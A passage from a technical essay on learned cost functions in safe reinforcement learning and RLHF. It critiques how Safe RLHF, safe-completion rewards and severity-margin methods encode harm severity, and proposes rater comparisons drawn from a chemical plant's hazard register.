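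The dead zone doesn't restore that information, because δ applies equally to a run that barely broke the limit and one that ended in disaster. The paper proves that the dead zone makes the tail heavier than before, but this doesn't show that the tail has the right weight. Of the values of δ tried before the agent's own training, 1 worked best and 2 made agents overcautious. During that training, the method adjusts δ until the share of runs with a learned cost above zero matches the share labelled unsafe. This is sensible, but it still accounts only for how many runs are unsafe, not how severe the violations are.

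### Safe RLHF

This approach became popular with language models, because nobody can write a formula for the harm in a paragraph of text. Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that score well. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan et al., 2023) was the first paper to combine RLHF with a constraint on cost.

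In "Safe RLHF", raters first marked each reply as safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then compared replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and the safety labels trained a cost model, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe. A Lagrange multiplier balanced reward against cost during training. After three rounds, the share of harmful replies on the team's test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100, all gave a worse balance between helpfulness and harmlessness.

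Raters also agreed with one another more often when the two questions were separated. They agreed 66.53% of the time on safety and 69% on helpfulness, compared with 61.65% when a single question covered both. Agreement on safety is still low, as it was among the teams that rated the ammonia plant. The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random error around a shared opinion. If half the raters firmly believe that insults are worse than bad medical advice and the other half firmly believe the opposite, the two get equal scores, even though none of the raters consider them equally bad.

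The constraint applies to the average cost, and safe replies have negative costs. Nine harmless replies at −1 therefore cancel out one harmful reply at +9. Vents created the same kind of credit when severity levels ran from −2 to 2. The method includes an offset that tightens the limit, but harmless replies can still cancel out harmful ones.

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to using comparisons. Five replies to one prompt produce ten comparisons but only five labels, and they construct a case in which the comparisons give a reply labelled safe a cost above zero only because the other replies are safer. This can happen, although Dai and colleagues' combined cost model still put about 86% of replies on the correct side of zero. Pandit and colleagues return to safe and unsafe labels, with a fixed penalty for exceeding the limit. Their cost lies between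 0 and 1, which removes the credits. But this cost is the classifier's confidence that a reply is unsafe, so an unmistakable insult can receive a higher cost than an ambiguous hint about a poison.

Other successors improve how the limit is enforced. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the finished model satisfies the limit. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) assumes that people's answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the chatbot unchanged and steers its replies with a score that combines reward and cost. All three depend on the learned cost, so a guarantee about average cost applies to harm only if the learned costs accurately reflect it.

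### Severity levels for harmful replies

Some datasets do record severity. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) sorted the harmful replies in *PKU-SafeRLHF* into 19 categories and three severity levels. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help, moderate harm usually breaks the law and needs professional or government intervention, and severe harm often affects whole groups and needs national or international resources. They trained a filter to recognise the levels, and it caught 64% of the severe cases. However, their cost model does not use these levels. Its training data labels every harmful reply +1 and every harmless one −1, so severity affects the cost only if raters happened to compare a severe reply with a milder one.

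OpenAI's method for GPT-5 does use severity in training. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give each reply a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both from 0 to 1, and multiply them:

$$r = h \times s$$

A reply that complies with the safety policy has *s* = 1, a severe or definite violation has *s* = 0, and mild or borderline violations fall in between. Multiplying helpfulness by *s*, rather than subtracting a penalty, ensures that no amount of helpfulness can compensate for a severe violation. But the score can't go below zero, so every severe violation gets the same score, as in a risk matrix whose top level has no upper limit.

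The gamble test for driving rewards also applies here. Suppose a full answer scores 1 if the grader accepts it and 0 if the grader finds a severe violation, while a cautious answer with safe alternatives always scores 0.5. The full answer has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of a violation is below 50%, whether the possible harm is a stolen bicycle or an epidemic.

Yuan and colleagues compared the method with training that teaches a model either to comply or to refuse, keeping the rest of the set-up unchanged. Human raters found a third fewer clearly unsafe replies, and the remaining failures were milder. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the severity grading contributed, because the comparison also changed the reward for helpful refusals. In tests on biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies were moderately or highly harmful,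 compared with 42.7% for the older o3, but those two models differ in many other ways.

The harm grades in these tests combine severity with likelihood, much like a risk matrix. As summarised in the paper, the grades overlap, because "negligible" includes anything extremely unlikely and "high" includes anything whose worst case is severe. A reply that makes a catastrophe very slightly more likely therefore fits both.

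Two 2026 papers turn severity into a margin, a minimum gap between two scores. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) use a language model to list the types of violation within a category, sort them by severity, and write stricter and more lenient versions of a safety rule. They then train their reward model to respond to how strict the rule is. They keep a pair of rules only if the stricter one reliably flags at least 95% of what the lenient one flags.

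They also tested whether the severity data helps, which few others do. In a version of the model without another of their additions, removing the severity data lowered accuracy on Dai and colleagues' comparisons from about 77% to 66%. This supports using the severity order, but it doesn't show how far apart the scores should be, because the margin is the same for every pair.

*Beyond Seeing* (2026) studies vision-language models that describe things an image doesn't contain. It rates each error from 0 to 3, divides by 3, and requires a larger gap between the good and bad descriptions when the error is worse. A rating of 3 counts three times as much as a rating of 1 because of how the levels are numbered. With the paper's settings, the worst errors start training with only about 2.5% more influence than errors rated 0.

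*MME-Safety* (2026) uses GPT-4o to score potential harm from 0 to 10 and compares models by average severity. Lethal and catastrophic harms both score from 7 to 10, so one death and a catastrophe differ by at most three points.

### Choosing comparisons from a hazard register

Learned costs are most useful where a hand-written formula leaves out context. Anyone watching the forest drone, for example, would have judged flying close to a person worse than flying close to a tree. Learned costs also replace constants such as the drone's 5 with people's stated judgements, though the dead zone and the margins add new constants. Learned costs can't determine how bad one event is relative to another if raters never see the events or always rank them the same way.

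A hazard register can help with both problems. Li and colleagues collected 18,000 of their 20,000 labels from runs by an agent already trained to respect the limit. At the reactor, 18,000 eight-hour batches cover about 16 years of operation and have roughly a 1 in 600 chance of including a rupture. Chirra and colleagues need fewer labels because they show evaluators only runs with unfamiliar states, but those runs can't include a rupture if the simulator never produces one. The safety team would have to write the rupture scenario from the cause, consequence and safeguards in the HAZOP row.

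The team should also choose comparisons that divide opinion. With 100 raters, an even split fixes a difference in cost to within about 0.2 units, while a 99 to 1 split fixes it only to within about 1. One way to get close decisions is to compare one event with several of a milder kind. The register has no hazard at severity level 3, so the team could add an invented one, such as a leak that stops production and costs $320,000:

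| One of these | Compared with | Equal in dollars at |
|---|---|---|
| Small relief release | 3, 10 or 30 gas vents | 10 |
| Leak that stops production | 3, 10 or 30 relief releases | 10 |
| Tank overfill with fire | 3, 10 or 30 such leaks | 10 |
| Vessel rupture | 3, 10 or 30 tank fires | 10 |

If raters are evenly split between one release and ten vents, then one release costs ten vents. This holds under both Bradley-Terry and normal errors, because both predict an even split when the costs are equal. As with a chain of gambles, errors multiply from step to step. A few comparisons that skip a step, such as one leak against 100 vents, would test whether the answers are consistent.

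Each scenario should describe the event as having already happened and omit its frequency and level numbers. A rater who knows that ruptures are rare may rate them as less severe, and the cost would then count frequency twice. For the same reason, the team shouldn't ask whether a day at 475 K is worse than a gas vent, because raters would have to guess how often the pump stops and the trip fails. The LOPA already has better estimates of both.

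The dollar figures are still useful. If raters put the balance at 50 tank fires per rupture instead of 10, they may be counting harm that the dollar figures miss, or they may have been unable to picture 10 fires. The team can ask them which it was. It should also fit the costs separately for operators and managers before pooling the answers, because an average could hide a disagreement between the two groups.
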